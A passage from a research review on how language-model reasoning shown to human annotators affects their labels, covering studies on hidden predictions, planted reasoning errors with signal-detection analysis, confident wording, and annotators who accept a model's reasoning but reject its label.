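The guessers' instructions matter too. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) includes a prompt for having one model predict another model's answer from an unfinished reasoning trace. The guesser must not solve the question, must rely only on cues in the reasoning for or against an option, must not treat the mention of an option as support for it, and must answer "N/A" if the direction isn't clear. Human guessers would need much the same warnings, particularly the one against solving the question, because someone who can see the quoted words "actually" and "this time" may decide that the message is sarcastic without using the model's argument.

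Leaks are harder to remove than to find. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses text-matching rules to find answers stated in mathematical reasoning, where many appear in a box or after the words "the answer". For science questions and questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, it needs a language model to judge whether the reasoning reveals the answer. Sentiment is more like these questions, because an editor could delete "negative" from every sentence of an analysis and the remark about the missing thanks would still favor one label. ReasonScaffold's examples create another leak, because an annotator can check which category's examples most resemble the utterance.

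### What hiding the label changes

Other researchers have directly tested showing people an explanation without its recommendation, though on questions with known answers. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and a chart of how strongly each feature of the house supported it. Another saw the same chart without the prediction, so they had to work out which price it supported. A third saw charts for all three prices and no prediction. The researchers chose the 12 houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

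| What people saw | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82% | 74% |
| Its evidence only | 59% | 54% |
| Evidence for every price | 76% | 53% |

Hiding the prediction made people much less likely to follow the model, but not noticeably better at judging when to follow it. Agreement fell by 23 points when the model was right and by 20 when it was wrong. When people saw evidence for all three prices, they resisted wrong predictions just as often, and their agreement with right ones fell much less. Some of the agreement in every row would have occurred without any help, but no group judged the houses unaided to measure how much.

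In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw the evidence without the prediction often ignored it and relied on the features of the house. Le and colleagues attributed this to the effort of working out which price the evidence supported. If they are right, hiding the label reduced the model's influence mainly by making its explanation hard to use. People who saw evidence for every price relied more on the explanation, including its mistakes. For one house, the evidence favoured the wrong price so clearly that everyone in that group chose it.

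In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Sometimes a simulated AI offered a relevant fact, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", but recommended neither meal. People chose correctly more often when they saw such a fact. On a later question that depended on the same fact, they closed 34% of the gap to a perfect score on average, compared with 14% when they had earlier learned only whether their answer was right. A replication with new participants gave similar results.

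In two earlier experiments, people saw the recommendation as well as the fact. They chose better at the time but learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right, even when they answered on their own first and could then revise, as in ReasonScaffold's two passes. Gajos and Mamykina think people learned from the explanation alone because they had to work out the answer. But the screen had also changed. Green arrows pointed to the explanation instead of the recommended meal, which may have drawn more attention to the explanation.

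This is the best evidence for ReasonScaffold's central idea, but it comes from a task in which the explanation nearly revealed the answer. Anyone who could see which meal contained avocado knew which one the AI favoured. The simulated AI was also always right, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would have caught a misleading fact. Together with the house-price results, it suggests a trade-off, because people can use reasoning only if it favours an answer, and reasoning that does so usually reveals the model's choice. An analysis of "actually" and "this time" probably reveals about as much as the avocado explanation did, and more than the chart of house features.

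ReasonScaffold had no later test like the one in the nutrition study, in which annotators would label new utterances without seeing any reasoning, so it can't show whether they learned anything they could use again.

### Revising after other people's reasons

Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava describe ReasonScaffold as an AI version of the Delphi method, in which experts judge independently, receive structured feedback from the rest of the panel, and revise their judgements. The method is meant to produce consensus, so more agreement is expected. But in a Delphi panel, a member who notices sarcasm can point it out to those who missed it. ReasonScaffold's annotators all saw reasoning from the same model and never from each other, so a lone annotator with a good reason had no way to persuade the rest.

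Crowdsourcing researchers have built systems that do pass on such reasons. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) asked workers whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place. The rules were intricate. For example, a national official counts as living in the country, but a city official doesn't count as living in the city. In one condition, workers who disagreed with another worker read that worker's written reason and could change their answer, and their accuracy rose by 6.8 percentage points. In another, pairs who disagreed debated their answers in a chat, and accuracy rose by 16.7 points. The chats took 225 seconds on average, compared with 14 for reading a reason.

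The researchers also used the chats to identify why people changed their answers. They attributed 79% of the changes to a convincing argument, 18% to learning something about the rules, and 3% to agreeing on what a concept in the question meant. In a word-association game, where more depended on meaning, agreement about a concept accounted for 28% of the changes. All of these questions had correct answers, so being convinced could be scored as a gain. On a question of tone, the chats would at least show which people had misunderstood the codebook and which had changed their reading of the text.

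Workers in this study read a reason only if it opposed their own answer, whereas ReasonScaffold's annotators read one for every utterance. Reading the reasons could therefore also have made ReasonScaffold's annotators more confident in labels they might otherwise have doubted. The revision rate does not capture this effect because it counts only changed labels.

The study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues comes closer to contested texts. In its second round, four annotators judged every reason for every label without knowing who had written it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the study's data as a test case because this round shows how consistent annotators are with themselves as well as with one another. Agreement on the labels (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers dropped labels whose reasons the writers themselves no longer accepted,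 and to 0.69 when they instead kept only labels whose reasons at least two of the other three annotators accepted. No model took part, so people's second thoughts and their colleagues' reasons can raise agreement substantially without one. Part of the increase comes from the filtering itself, though, because removing unpopular labels necessarily raises agreement.

These annotators could accept a colleague's reason and still keep their own label, which ReasonScaffold's annotators could not do. In ReasonScaffold, someone who finds both readings of "Wow, you actually fixed it this time" reasonable has to pick one, and the spreadsheet shows only whether they revised their label. When annotators could do both, they often kept their own view. Of the 153 reasons for "neutral" that either the writer or most of the other annotators rejected, the writer still supported 92. If ReasonScaffold's sentiment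 figures are right, its dissenters hardly ever kept their original labels.

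## Experiments that plant errors in the reasoning

Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava's warning that the model's reasoning could be wrong helps only those annotators who can tell when it is. Researchers can test this ability by inserting an error at a known point in sound reasoning and counting how many readers notice. Park and colleagues did this with moral judgements in a paper they first posted in November 2025 and later revised.

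### One explanation per reader

The researchers took 400 scenarios from MORALISE, a collection of images with short descriptions. Half of the scenarios were labelled morally acceptable and half unacceptable. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote two step-by-step explanations for each scenario, one with the verdict that matched the MORALISE label and one with the opposite verdict. 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, each read one of the 800 explanations.

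About a quarter of the explanations stayed clean, and the researchers planted one error in each of the others. An invented scenario shows the three kinds. A photo shows a man wheeling a bicycle away from a rack, and the caption says that it belongs to his neighbour and that he didn't ask. Clean reasoning might be:

> The bicycle belongs to the neighbour. The man is taking it without asking. People have a right to decide who uses their property. This is morally wrong.

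| Planted error | What it does | In the bicycle example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Skips a premise or a step | Deletes the sentence about property |
| Contradiction | Conflicts with another step | Adds "The neighbour had agreed to lend it" |
| Hallucination | Invents a detail | Adds "The neighbour is chasing him" |

The researchers also varied the tone at random. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones used "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones used "definitely" and "it is evident that".

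Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

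Average agreement was near the midpoint of 4, probably because half the verdicts contradicted the MORALISE label. Trust was below the midpoint in every row, so the paper's word "high" is too strong for trust after an omission.

### Noticing an error and being willing to report one

The 15.5% in the first row are false alarms, since those people reported an error in reasoning that the researchers had checked and found error-free. Some of the people who reported an error in flawed reasoning would presumably have reported one even if the reasoning had been error-free.

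Signal detection theory deals with this by separating two quantities. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. The criterion is how much evidence of a flaw that person needs before reporting it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures of AI assistance, accuracy and agreement with the AI, can't reveal a shift in the criterion. The formulas, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives them, are

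> sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

> criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of flawed explanations that people report. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For omissions, *z*(0.394) is −0.27 and *z*(0.155) is −1.02, and subtracting the second from the first gives a sensitivity of about 0.75. The same calculation gives 1.51 for contradictions and 1.44 for hallucinations.

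A sensitivity of 0 would mean that people couldn't tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Someone with a sensitivity of 0.75 who saw a sound and a flawed explanation side by side would pick out the flawed one about 70% of the time. Someone with a sensitivity of 1.51 or 1.44 would pick it out about 85% of the time. With roughly 200 people per condition, each sensitivity has a margin of error of about 0.3, so contradictions and hallucinations were about equally easy to notice and omissions were clearly harder.

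The criterion was above zero for all three errors, so people leaned toward reporting no error. The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. About three quarters of the explanations were flawed, so someone who knew this and considered both kinds of mistake equally bad should have reported errors much more readily. But each participant saw only one explanation and had no way to know how common the flaws were.

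Someone who answers "yes" also hasn't necessarily found the planted error. If 15.5% of people report an error whatever they read, and everyone else reports one only after noticing it, then about 28% noticed the omissions ((0.394 − 0.155) / 0.845). The same calculation gives 63% for contradictions and 60% for hallucinations.

Asking people to point to the faulty step would settle this. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) did so in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, with 50 people and six layouts for a model's answers to maths, logic and factual questions. Participants most often picked a layout that splits the problem into subproblems as the best for locating errors. It did help them find the right step, in 90.5% of cases, but it also had the highest false-alarm rate, at 20.8%. Plain step-by-step reasoning had the lowest, at 7.7%. Judging by the percentages, these two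 rates are probably 5 of 24 answers and 2 of 26, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

### What people thought of the reasoning after missing an error

The averages for agreement and trust combine people who noticed an error with people who missed it, but the paper's correlations allow a rough separation. Reporting an error correlated at −0.29 with agreement and −0.45 with trust. Given how widely the ratings varied, this means people who reported an error rated their agreement about 1 point lower, and their trust about 1.4 points lower, than people who didn't.

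If those gaps were the same in every condition, people who missed an omission gave average ratings of about 4.4 for agreement and 3.4 for trust, the same as people who read clean reasoning and reported no errors. The estimates are 4.2 and 3.3 for people who missed a contradiction, and 4.1 and 3.1 for those who missed a hallucination. On these estimates, errors that went unnoticed barely lowered agreement and trust, even when they were contradictions.

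Park and colleagues also counted the people who missed an error and rated agreement or trust at 5 or more. The share was 42% for omissions when the verdict matched the MORALISE label and 35% when it didn't, compared with 9% to 14% for the other errors. The omission figures are higher partly because more people miss omissions. The figures are also less certain than reported. The published margin on the 42% is 6 points either way, which would take about 260 people, but the design put only about 100 in each of these groups.

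### Whether people excuse reasoning they already agree with

Park and colleagues warned in their original abstract that explanations can foster "confirmation bias". They replaced the term with "blind trust" in the revised abstract, but they still argue in the paper that users bypass flawed reasoning when they agree with the verdict. If they are right, someone who already thinks that taking the bicycle is wrong sees a verdict they agree with and doesn't check the steps.

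The negative correlation between agreement and error reports fits that reading, but it would also appear if people checked the steps first and agreed less when they found a mistake. Some of the correlation must arise this way, because planting a contradiction lowered average agreement by about 0.7 points. The order of the questions could also add to it, since someone who has just reported an error may feel obliged to rate the verdict lower.

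The explanations without planted errors provide better evidence. People reported an error in 4% of them when the verdict matched the MORALISE label, but in 27% when it didn't. The researchers chose the verdicts, so participants' views of the reasoning can't have affected whether the verdict matched the label. People seem to find fault with reasoning more readily when they dislike its conclusion.

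That isn't necessarily a bias. If an argument is valid and its conclusion is false, at least one of its premises must be false too. A reader who is sure that taking the bicycle is wrong therefore has good reason to suspect a mistake in even a tidy argument that it's fine. The clean reasoning for unpopular verdicts may also have been weaker, since GPT-4V had a harder case to make. The sensitivities calculated from the 15.5% average false-alarm rate are approximate, because that rate depends so much on the verdict.

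The study did not record what participants thought before they read anything. The MORALISE label stands in for popular opinion, not each participant's own. Agreement measured afterwards can't replace the missing record, because the verdict alone may have produced that agreement, as in the trolley experiment in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. Agreement with a verdict also doesn't measure approval of the reasoning, because people can find an explanation coherent and still reject its label.

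Measuring prior opinions is feasible. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios before and after talking to a chatbot. Their ratings moved in the direction the researchers had told the chatbot to push, and didn't move after conversations with a control chatbot. A planted-error study could collect ratings the same way some days in advance, then give each person a verdict chosen at random to match or oppose their own. If people miss more errors when the verdict matches, but report no fewer errors when none were planted, then agreeing with a verdict makes people check its reasoning less carefully.

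### Confident wording

Of the people who read hedged reasoning, 50.4% reported an error, compared with 40.5% of those who read confident reasoning. Neutral wording gave about the same result as hedging. Tone made no measurable difference to agreement or trust, so the paper's results don't support its conclusion that confident tones "inflate reliance".

The direction of the effect is a little surprising, because on content alone, confident wording should have made errors easier to object to. If a photo has no dog in it, "there is clearly a dog" is plainly false, while "there may be a dog" is harder to fault. These participants may have been more open to the tone because, unlike people who meet certainty cues in fact-checking, they had nothing to look up that would settle the verdict.

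Park and colleagues conclude that confidence suppresses scrutiny. But people may have scrutinised the reasoning just as well and been more reluctant to contradict a writer who sounded sure. Only the false-alarm rate can distinguish these explanations. Suppose that confident wording lowers reports of omissions from 42% to 32%. If the false-alarm rate stays at 15.5%, sensitivity falls from 0.81 to 0.55, which means people have become worse at noticing omissions. If it falls to 10%, sensitivity stays at 0.81, and people have only become less willing to report omissions.

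The published tone figures can't settle this because they seem to include the clean explanations. The rate averages 58% across the three kinds of flawed reasoning and 48% across all four conditions. If the tone figures covered only flawed reasoning, neutral wording would need a rate of about 84% to produce the 58% average, which is inconsistent with hedging making little difference. So the drop from 50.4% to 40.5% combines missed errors with avoided false alarms. The appendix reports the effect for each type of error, with drops of up to 10 points, but not for clean reasoning.

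Even with that breakdown, the study would be too small, because only about 67 people read clean reasoning in each tone. False-alarm rates of 15.5% and 10% would differ by about four people. A follow-up would need many more clean explanations. It could also ask people how sure they are that there is an error, since someone reluctant to say "yes" may still admit to a suspicion.

Presentation alone can also shift the criterion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The models wrongly rejected 39% of good recommendations when shown no account of the reasoning, and 60% when shown a detailed walkthrough. They caught nearly all the bad ones throughout, and their sensitivity hardly changed. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, so anyone who measured only accuracy would have seen an apparent loss of ability.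 Because the judges were models and could always see the review that exposed each error, the result is only weak evidence of how people respond to tone. It does show why researchers need to check the criterion when error reports change.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closest to that check for hedging, because it reports acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately. When the researchers hedged only the wrong outputs, acceptance of those fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct outputs barely changed. But in that condition the hedges marked the errors for people. When the system hedged according to its own uncertainty, acceptance fell by 16 points on the errors it had flagged and by 18 points on correct outputs. Neither drop was statistically significant, but together they look more like general caution than a better ability to tell right outputs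 from wrong ones.

### Whether a missing step is an error

Most everyday arguments leave a premise unstated, and philosophers call such arguments enthymemes. Few readers of the bicycle example need to be told that people have a right to decide who uses their property, so someone who reads the version without that sentence and reports no error may have easily supplied the premise themselves. Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have thought some of the omitted steps "too obvious to mention".

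The wording of the question makes this objection stronger. Participants had to say whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. A missing premise isn't a factual error, and people without training in logic may not think of it as a logical one. The researchers tested how much wording matters by putting the same explanations to a model acting as judge:

| What the judge had to look for | False alarms on clean reasoning | Omissions caught | Sensitivity to omissions |
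|---|---|---|---|
| A factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 0.35 |
| Any of the three errors, with definitions | 20% | 79% | 1.65 |
| The same, with special attention to missing premises | 50% | 90% | 1.28 |

The sensitivities are calculated from the published rates. With definitions, the judge caught 48 percentage points more of the omissions and raised no more false alarms, so many of its earlier misses occurred because the first wording didn't define omissions as errors. Telling it to look hard for missing premises raised the catch rate again but lowered its sensitivity, because it also reported gaps in half of the clean explanations. Human readers saw only the first wording, without definitions. Some of them might also do much better with definitions, and until someone tests this, the 39.4% reflects both what people notice and what they regard as an error.

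In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), model judges assessed whether an answer followed from a worked solution. The largest judge flagged 29% of solutions with an invented fact but only 5% of those with a deleted step. The paper calls it defensible to pass a solution when the missing step can be inferred from the rest, and treats the low rate as insensitivity to gaps, not as proof that the judge accepts bad reasoning. The same caution should apply when people fail to flag a deleted step.

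This objection doesn't refute the finding, though. More than twice as many people reported an error after an omission as after clean reasoning, so readers noticed at least some of the missing steps. A useful follow-up would have independent readers rate how easily each deleted step can be inferred. This would show whether people overlook only the obvious steps, which is little cause for concern, or also overlook steps they can't reconstruct, which would mean they are accepting conclusions without support.

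The objection also affects the claim that omissions are the most common error in real model output. Park and colleagues had GPT-4 classify 1,200 explanations from six models. Omissions were the most common error in the three proprietary models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), at 36% to 42%. The three open models produced more hallucinations and contradictions. If many of these omissions were ordinary shortcuts, that would explain why models produce so many and why readers don't mind them.

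All six models are old now, and the evidence on a newer one is weak. The researchers tried three prompts on GPT-5.2, and the judge flagged errors in 19% to 26% of its explanations. But the judge also flagged errors in 20% of explanations that people had checked and found error-free, so a model that made no errors would have been flagged at about the same rate.

### From moral images to text labels

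Participants in this study rated their agreement with a verdict once, after reading it, and did not label anything themselves. No group judged the scenarios without the reasoning. We therefore can't calculate a revision rate or steering effect from the results, or tell how far flawed reasoning would move an annotator's label. The results do show which flaws a reader is likely to notice, which matters because a flaw can't make readers more cautious if they don't notice it.

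Contradictions should be about as easy to see in an explanation of a text as in an explanation of a photo. Hallucinations could be easy or hard to see, depending on what the model invents. Suppose a customer writes "Wow, you actually fixed it this time". If the model says the customer used the word "finally", an annotator can see at once that the word isn't in the message. An invented exasperated tone is harder to catch, because the annotator has nothing on the screen to compare it with.

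Some omissions matter more when annotators have to apply a codebook. Suppose a policy counts a post as hateful only if it attacks a protected group, and a model quotes an insult and concludes that the post is hateful without identifying any group. The model has skipped the step that the decision depends on. Annotators who know the policy may notice the gap sooner than someone reading about a stranger's bicycle, or they may fill it in from habit after the first hundred posts. We can't tell which from a study that shows each person only one explanation.

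The experiment didn't test explanations that omit evidence against their label. The researchers deleted steps that supported the verdict, which made the argument weaker, but the omissions in a one-sided explanation usually make its argument look stronger. For example, the argument that the support message is negative cites "actually" and "this time" but leaves out that the customer confirms the repair. No step in that argument is missing, so a reader who checks it line by line will find nothing wrong. To test whether annotators notice such omissions, researchers would have to start with an explanation that weighs both sides, delete the evidence against the label, and count how many annotators go back to the text and find it.

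## Studies in which people accept the reasoning and reject the label

An annotator can find nothing wrong with an explanation and still reject its label. Suppose a model labels the message "Wow, you actually fixed it this time" as negative. An annotator's opinions of the reasoning and of the label can combine in four ways:

| Model's reasoning | Annotator accepts "negative" | Annotator rejects "negative" |
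|---|---|---|
| Coherent: "This time" points to earlier failures, so the praise is sarcastic | Also hears sarcasm | Agrees that earlier repairs failed, but thinks this makes the relief sincere |
| Incoherent: The customer is delighted, so the message is negative | Hears sarcasm anyway and ignores the explanation | Notices the contradiction and keeps "positive" |

An annotator who rejects a model's reasoning and one who accepts the reasoning but rejects its label may both keep their original label. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask the same person about both the reasoning and the label. When Park and colleagues did this, people who found no error in sound reasoning rated their agreement with the verdict at only about 4.4 out of 7. Most other studies either ask people only to rate explanations, or compare people's reasons with a model's without showing anyone the model's reasons.

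### People who kept their own label

Wang and colleagues' study of political slant in news excerpts has the best record of people who read a model's reasons and were not persuaded. Participants' first labels differed from GPT-4o's in 144 cases. The published totals imply that they kept 96 of these labels and changed 6 to a third label. They kept 55 of 68 after a one-sentence explanation and 41 of 76 after a longer one.

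One participant wrote, "I understand the AI's reasoning, but I disagree with the conclusion." We can't tell how many others felt the same way. The researchers classified only 32 of the 372 comments as disagreeing with the AI and 23 as mixed, so at least 41 of the 96 kept labels came with no stated objection or doubt. Half of all the comments didn't react to the AI, and often just described the article. One participant complained that the AI looked at which policy an article discussed, not how the article discussed it. That participant may accept every observation in the explanation and still think it is about the wrong thing.

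Participants in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) described similar experiences with moral questions. Some thought the AI knew more about ethics than they did. One reread the question and decided that their own answer was more moral after all. Another thought the AI disagreed with them because it wasn't fully trained yet, which is a reason to distrust the AI but not a criticism of its argument.

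A study can't provide this kind of evidence if people see the reasoning before giving their own label. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) showed 300 people an AI judge's assessments of misleading text, with its reasoning, and asked whether they agreed. The majority agreed with the judge throughout. The researchers acknowledge that anchoring probably influenced the answers.

### Reasonable explanations from models that label poorly

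*Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024) tested models that are now several generations old. The models labelled texts for emotions and moral foundations, which are broad concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The prompts contained up to 15 worked examples with reasoning written by an expert.

Two experts then judged the models' output. They counted reasoning as reasonable if it was relevant to the text and described it plausibly. They counted a label as reasonable if it followed directly from the reasoning, regardless of the text.

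| Model and task | Reasoning reasonable | Label follows from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, moral foundations | 99% | 87% |
| GPT-4o, emotions | 95% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B, moral foundations | 92% | 91% |
| Llama 3 70B, emotions | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-4o with randomised examples, moral foundations | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-4o with randomised examples, emotions | 89% | 94% |

(The paper's description of its setup lists GPT-4o mini, so "GPT-4o" here is probably the smaller model.)

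In the randomised prompts, the researchers drew the texts, labels and reasoning independently, so the reasoning in an example was usually unrelated to its text. The model still wrote reasonable-looking explanations for most new texts. Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that larger models have habitual patterns of reasoning about these subjects and that the examples have little effect on them.

The same models matched the human labels poorly. Adding reasoning to the examples didn't improve their already weak performance on moral foundations, and it barely helped the best models on emotions. The larger models' predictions were closer to those they made with randomised prompts than to the human labels.

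The experts judged whether each label followed from the reasoning but didn't say whether they accepted the label, so the 13% figure isn't a rate of rejected labels. An expert could think a label was wrong and still mark it as following from the reasoning. The 99% figure for the reasoning doesn't show that the models understood the texts either, because an explanation that missed sarcasm could still count as reasonable, and the researchers noticed that models routinely missed it. An explanation can therefore be relevant, plausible and consistent with its label even when the model has misread the text.

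In 13% of the moral cases, GPT-4o's label didn't follow from the reasoning it had just written, and with randomised examples this happened in more than half. An annotator who checks only whether the reasoning sounds sensible would miss the mismatch.

### Ratings that depend on the label

In *Explain the Flag*, annotators gave lower content ratings to explanations of misclassified texts. This may be partly because they rejected the label, not because they noticed bad reasoning. The content rating measured how well an explanation reflected why the text was hate speech, and annotators who think a text is harmless can hardly give a high rating to any account of why it is hateful, however well argued.

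The study has no separate scores for misclassified texts. The researchers link Claude's lower content score in Greek (3.35 out of 5, compared with 4.24 in English) partly to its more frequent false alarms in Greek. Claude's fluency score fell less, from 4.66 to 4.12. False alarms can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama-based systems' content score also fell, from 3.92 in English to 3.19 in Greek, even though 82% of the texts they flagged in each language were hateful by majority vote.

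Explanations received high ratings despite poor labels in one study but not in the other, at least partly because only the second study's criteria included correctness. The persuasiveness ratings of GPT-3's arguments about tweets may also have mixed the quality of the reasoning with the correctness of the label.

*I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest examples of good explanations for labels that differ from the reference. Eight models labeled internet memes for sarcasm, metaphor and other figurative meanings, and two raters scored their explanations of 90 memes on seven criteria. Models called two of the memes sarcastic when the reference label, a majority vote of three crowdworkers, was "not sarcastic". One explanation was that the meme mocked age limits on simple pleasures. Both raters judged that the explanations for these two memes met all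 seven criteria.

One of those criteria was whether the explanation accurately conveyed what the person who posted the meme meant, so the raters came close to accepting the label as well. The different label came from the crowdworkers, who never saw the explanation.

Zhou and colleagues reasonably conclude that a minority label isn't necessarily an error, but these models assigned figurative meaning to almost every meme. Of the 495 memes with no figurative meaning according to the reference, the largest model from each of the three families identified very few as non-figurative. A model that nearly always answers "sarcastic" will give that answer for some memes where a good case for sarcasm exists and for others where it doesn't. One model labelled a motivational meme reading "Planning Like A Boss" sarcastic and then gave an explanation saying it contained no sarcasm.

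### The same label for different reasons

People can also accept a label but not the model's reasons for it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected human and model judgements of 500 short moral scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority in 88% to 89% of cases. For three of the five scenario types, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list.

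In one scenario, someone is asked whether they are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across all the scenarios about duties and excuses, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (38% of the time), and the three leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%).

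People also shared few reasons with each other, only slightly more than they shared with a model. The researchers measured overlap as the number of moral principles both parties chose divided by the number either chose. If one person chooses harm and respect and another chooses only harm, the overlap is 0.5. In the scenarios about duties, the average overlap was 0.265 between two people and 0.235 between a person and a model. In the scenarios about everyday wrongdoing, the averages were 0.420 and 0.350.

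The leading models overlapped more with one another (0.478 and 0.687). Annotators shown a leading model's reasoning would see a narrower range of reasons than their colleagues could offer, and switching to another leading model might not add many new ones. Nobody in the study saw the models' reasons, so we don't know whether reading them would have changed anyone's own reasons.

People can also reason alike but choose different labels. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, studied annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another. In one case, two annotators both reasoned that the first sentence didn't mention something in the second, but one chose "neutral" and the other "contradiction". In one of the study's two datasets, the overlap in annotators' types of reasoning was nearly the same when all four chose the same label (0.62) as when they split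 two against two (0.60).

People can also change their reasons without changing their labels. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), five annotators judged statements against a text and against a picture. The researchers examined 170 statements for which the pattern of disagreement had changed. Annotators clearly kept the same label in 391 pairs of judgements, but gave a different reason in 157 of them (40%). If an explanation changed people's reasons but not their labels, the revision rate would be zero even though they now read the text differently.

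### What persistent disagreement can mean

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of disagreement. Annotators may misunderstand or misapply the task, and need better training and checks. The policy may be ambiguous, and need clearer wording. Or people may have different values, which requires discussing how to include their views. Someone who rejects a model's label may also have information the model lacks, or may not have considered its argument.

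| Possible cause | Follow-up | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Different definition | Give the annotator and the model a more precise rule and ask again | Their labels now match |
| Social knowledge the model lacks | Ask what the annotator knows that isn't in the text, and tell the model | The model changes its label |
| Annotator error | Weeks later, show the annotator their own label and reason without a name | The annotator rejects them |
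| Refusal to engage | Ask the annotator to restate the model's main reason | The annotator can't, or only criticises AI |
| Different values | Do all of the above | The disagreement remains |

**Definitions.** *Explain the Flag* couldn't use the labels in its source datasets, partly because many English tweets marked as harmless were derogatory under the United Nations definition it adopted. In the study of news excerpts, two trained researchers who checked the labels disagreed mainly about how much slant makes an article biased, and seldom about the slant's direction.

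Clarifying the rule should remove disagreements of this kind. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) revised its guidelines after a pilot with about 50 samples, then had five people label each text. It argues that unclear guidelines didn't cause the remaining disagreement, because all five people chose different labels only about 1% of the time. But if guidelines are vague about the boundary between two labels, people will split between those two, so five different labels would be rare anyway. Having people relabel the same texts after the revision would be a better test.

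**Social knowledge.** Half the models in the meme study failed to interpret a joke about people who pay $1,000 for a phone but resent paying 99 cents for an app. In an example from Machidon and colleagues, a seller expects a recommendation from a customer who bought a nice truck. All the annotators found this reasonable, but the leading models didn't. The models may have lacked information about the custom, or may have applied a stricter standard for what people deserve. Adding the custom to the prompt would help to show which explanation is right.

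The second round of the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues exposed at least one annotation error in 188 of the 500 sentence pairs. A model can help find such errors. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw a model's labels only after giving their own. The model had caught clues they had overlooked, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) recommends asking annotators to mark the expression behind each label. This would make such errors easier to spot, but it would work less well for an implied attitude that no single expression conveys.

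According to *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), people who give different answers with high confidence see the case differently and aren't merely unsure. Researchers should ask about confidence before they show an explanation. In the news study, average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 out of 7 after people saw GPT-4o's output, and it rose about equally whether or not GPT-4o's label matched the publisher's political rating.

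Most of these follow-ups depend on people describing their own reasons, and Oesterling and colleagues warn that such accounts can be rationalisations. For each annotator, they instead train a simple model that predicts the person's labels from what the texts mention. A smaller project could ask people to label edited texts. If deleting "this time" from the support message changes an annotator's label, the phrase affected that label, whatever reason the annotator gives.

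Checking whether other people reject the model's label also helps to explain a disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that models' labels differ from people's mostly on texts that people also label differently from one another. A person who rejects a label that both the model and their colleagues chose may well have made a mistake. If everyone rejects the model's label, the model has probably missed something.

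### Whether annotators should converge

Platforms have good reason to want moderators to agree, since two people who post equivalent messages should get the same decision. Discussion also resolves some disagreements. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled examples separately, without seeing a model's prediction, then discussed the ones they disagreed on and reached complete agreement in nearly all cases. Most of the changes went in the same direction, which the researchers take as a sign that contradictions are easy to miss. One expert can point out a contradiction to another, but nobody can settle whether a customer sounds relieved by pointing to something similar in the text.

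Many differences between annotators are consistent, which is the argument against convergence. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that the annotators in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' dataset differ in how often they choose each label and in whom they tend to agree with. In a dataset that Hong and colleagues examined, one annotator relied on inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 16% and 20%. If these are different ways of reading, persuading everyone to adopt one of them destroys information. But consistency alone doesn't prove that a reading is legitimate, since an annotator who has misunderstood the guidelines will also be consistent.

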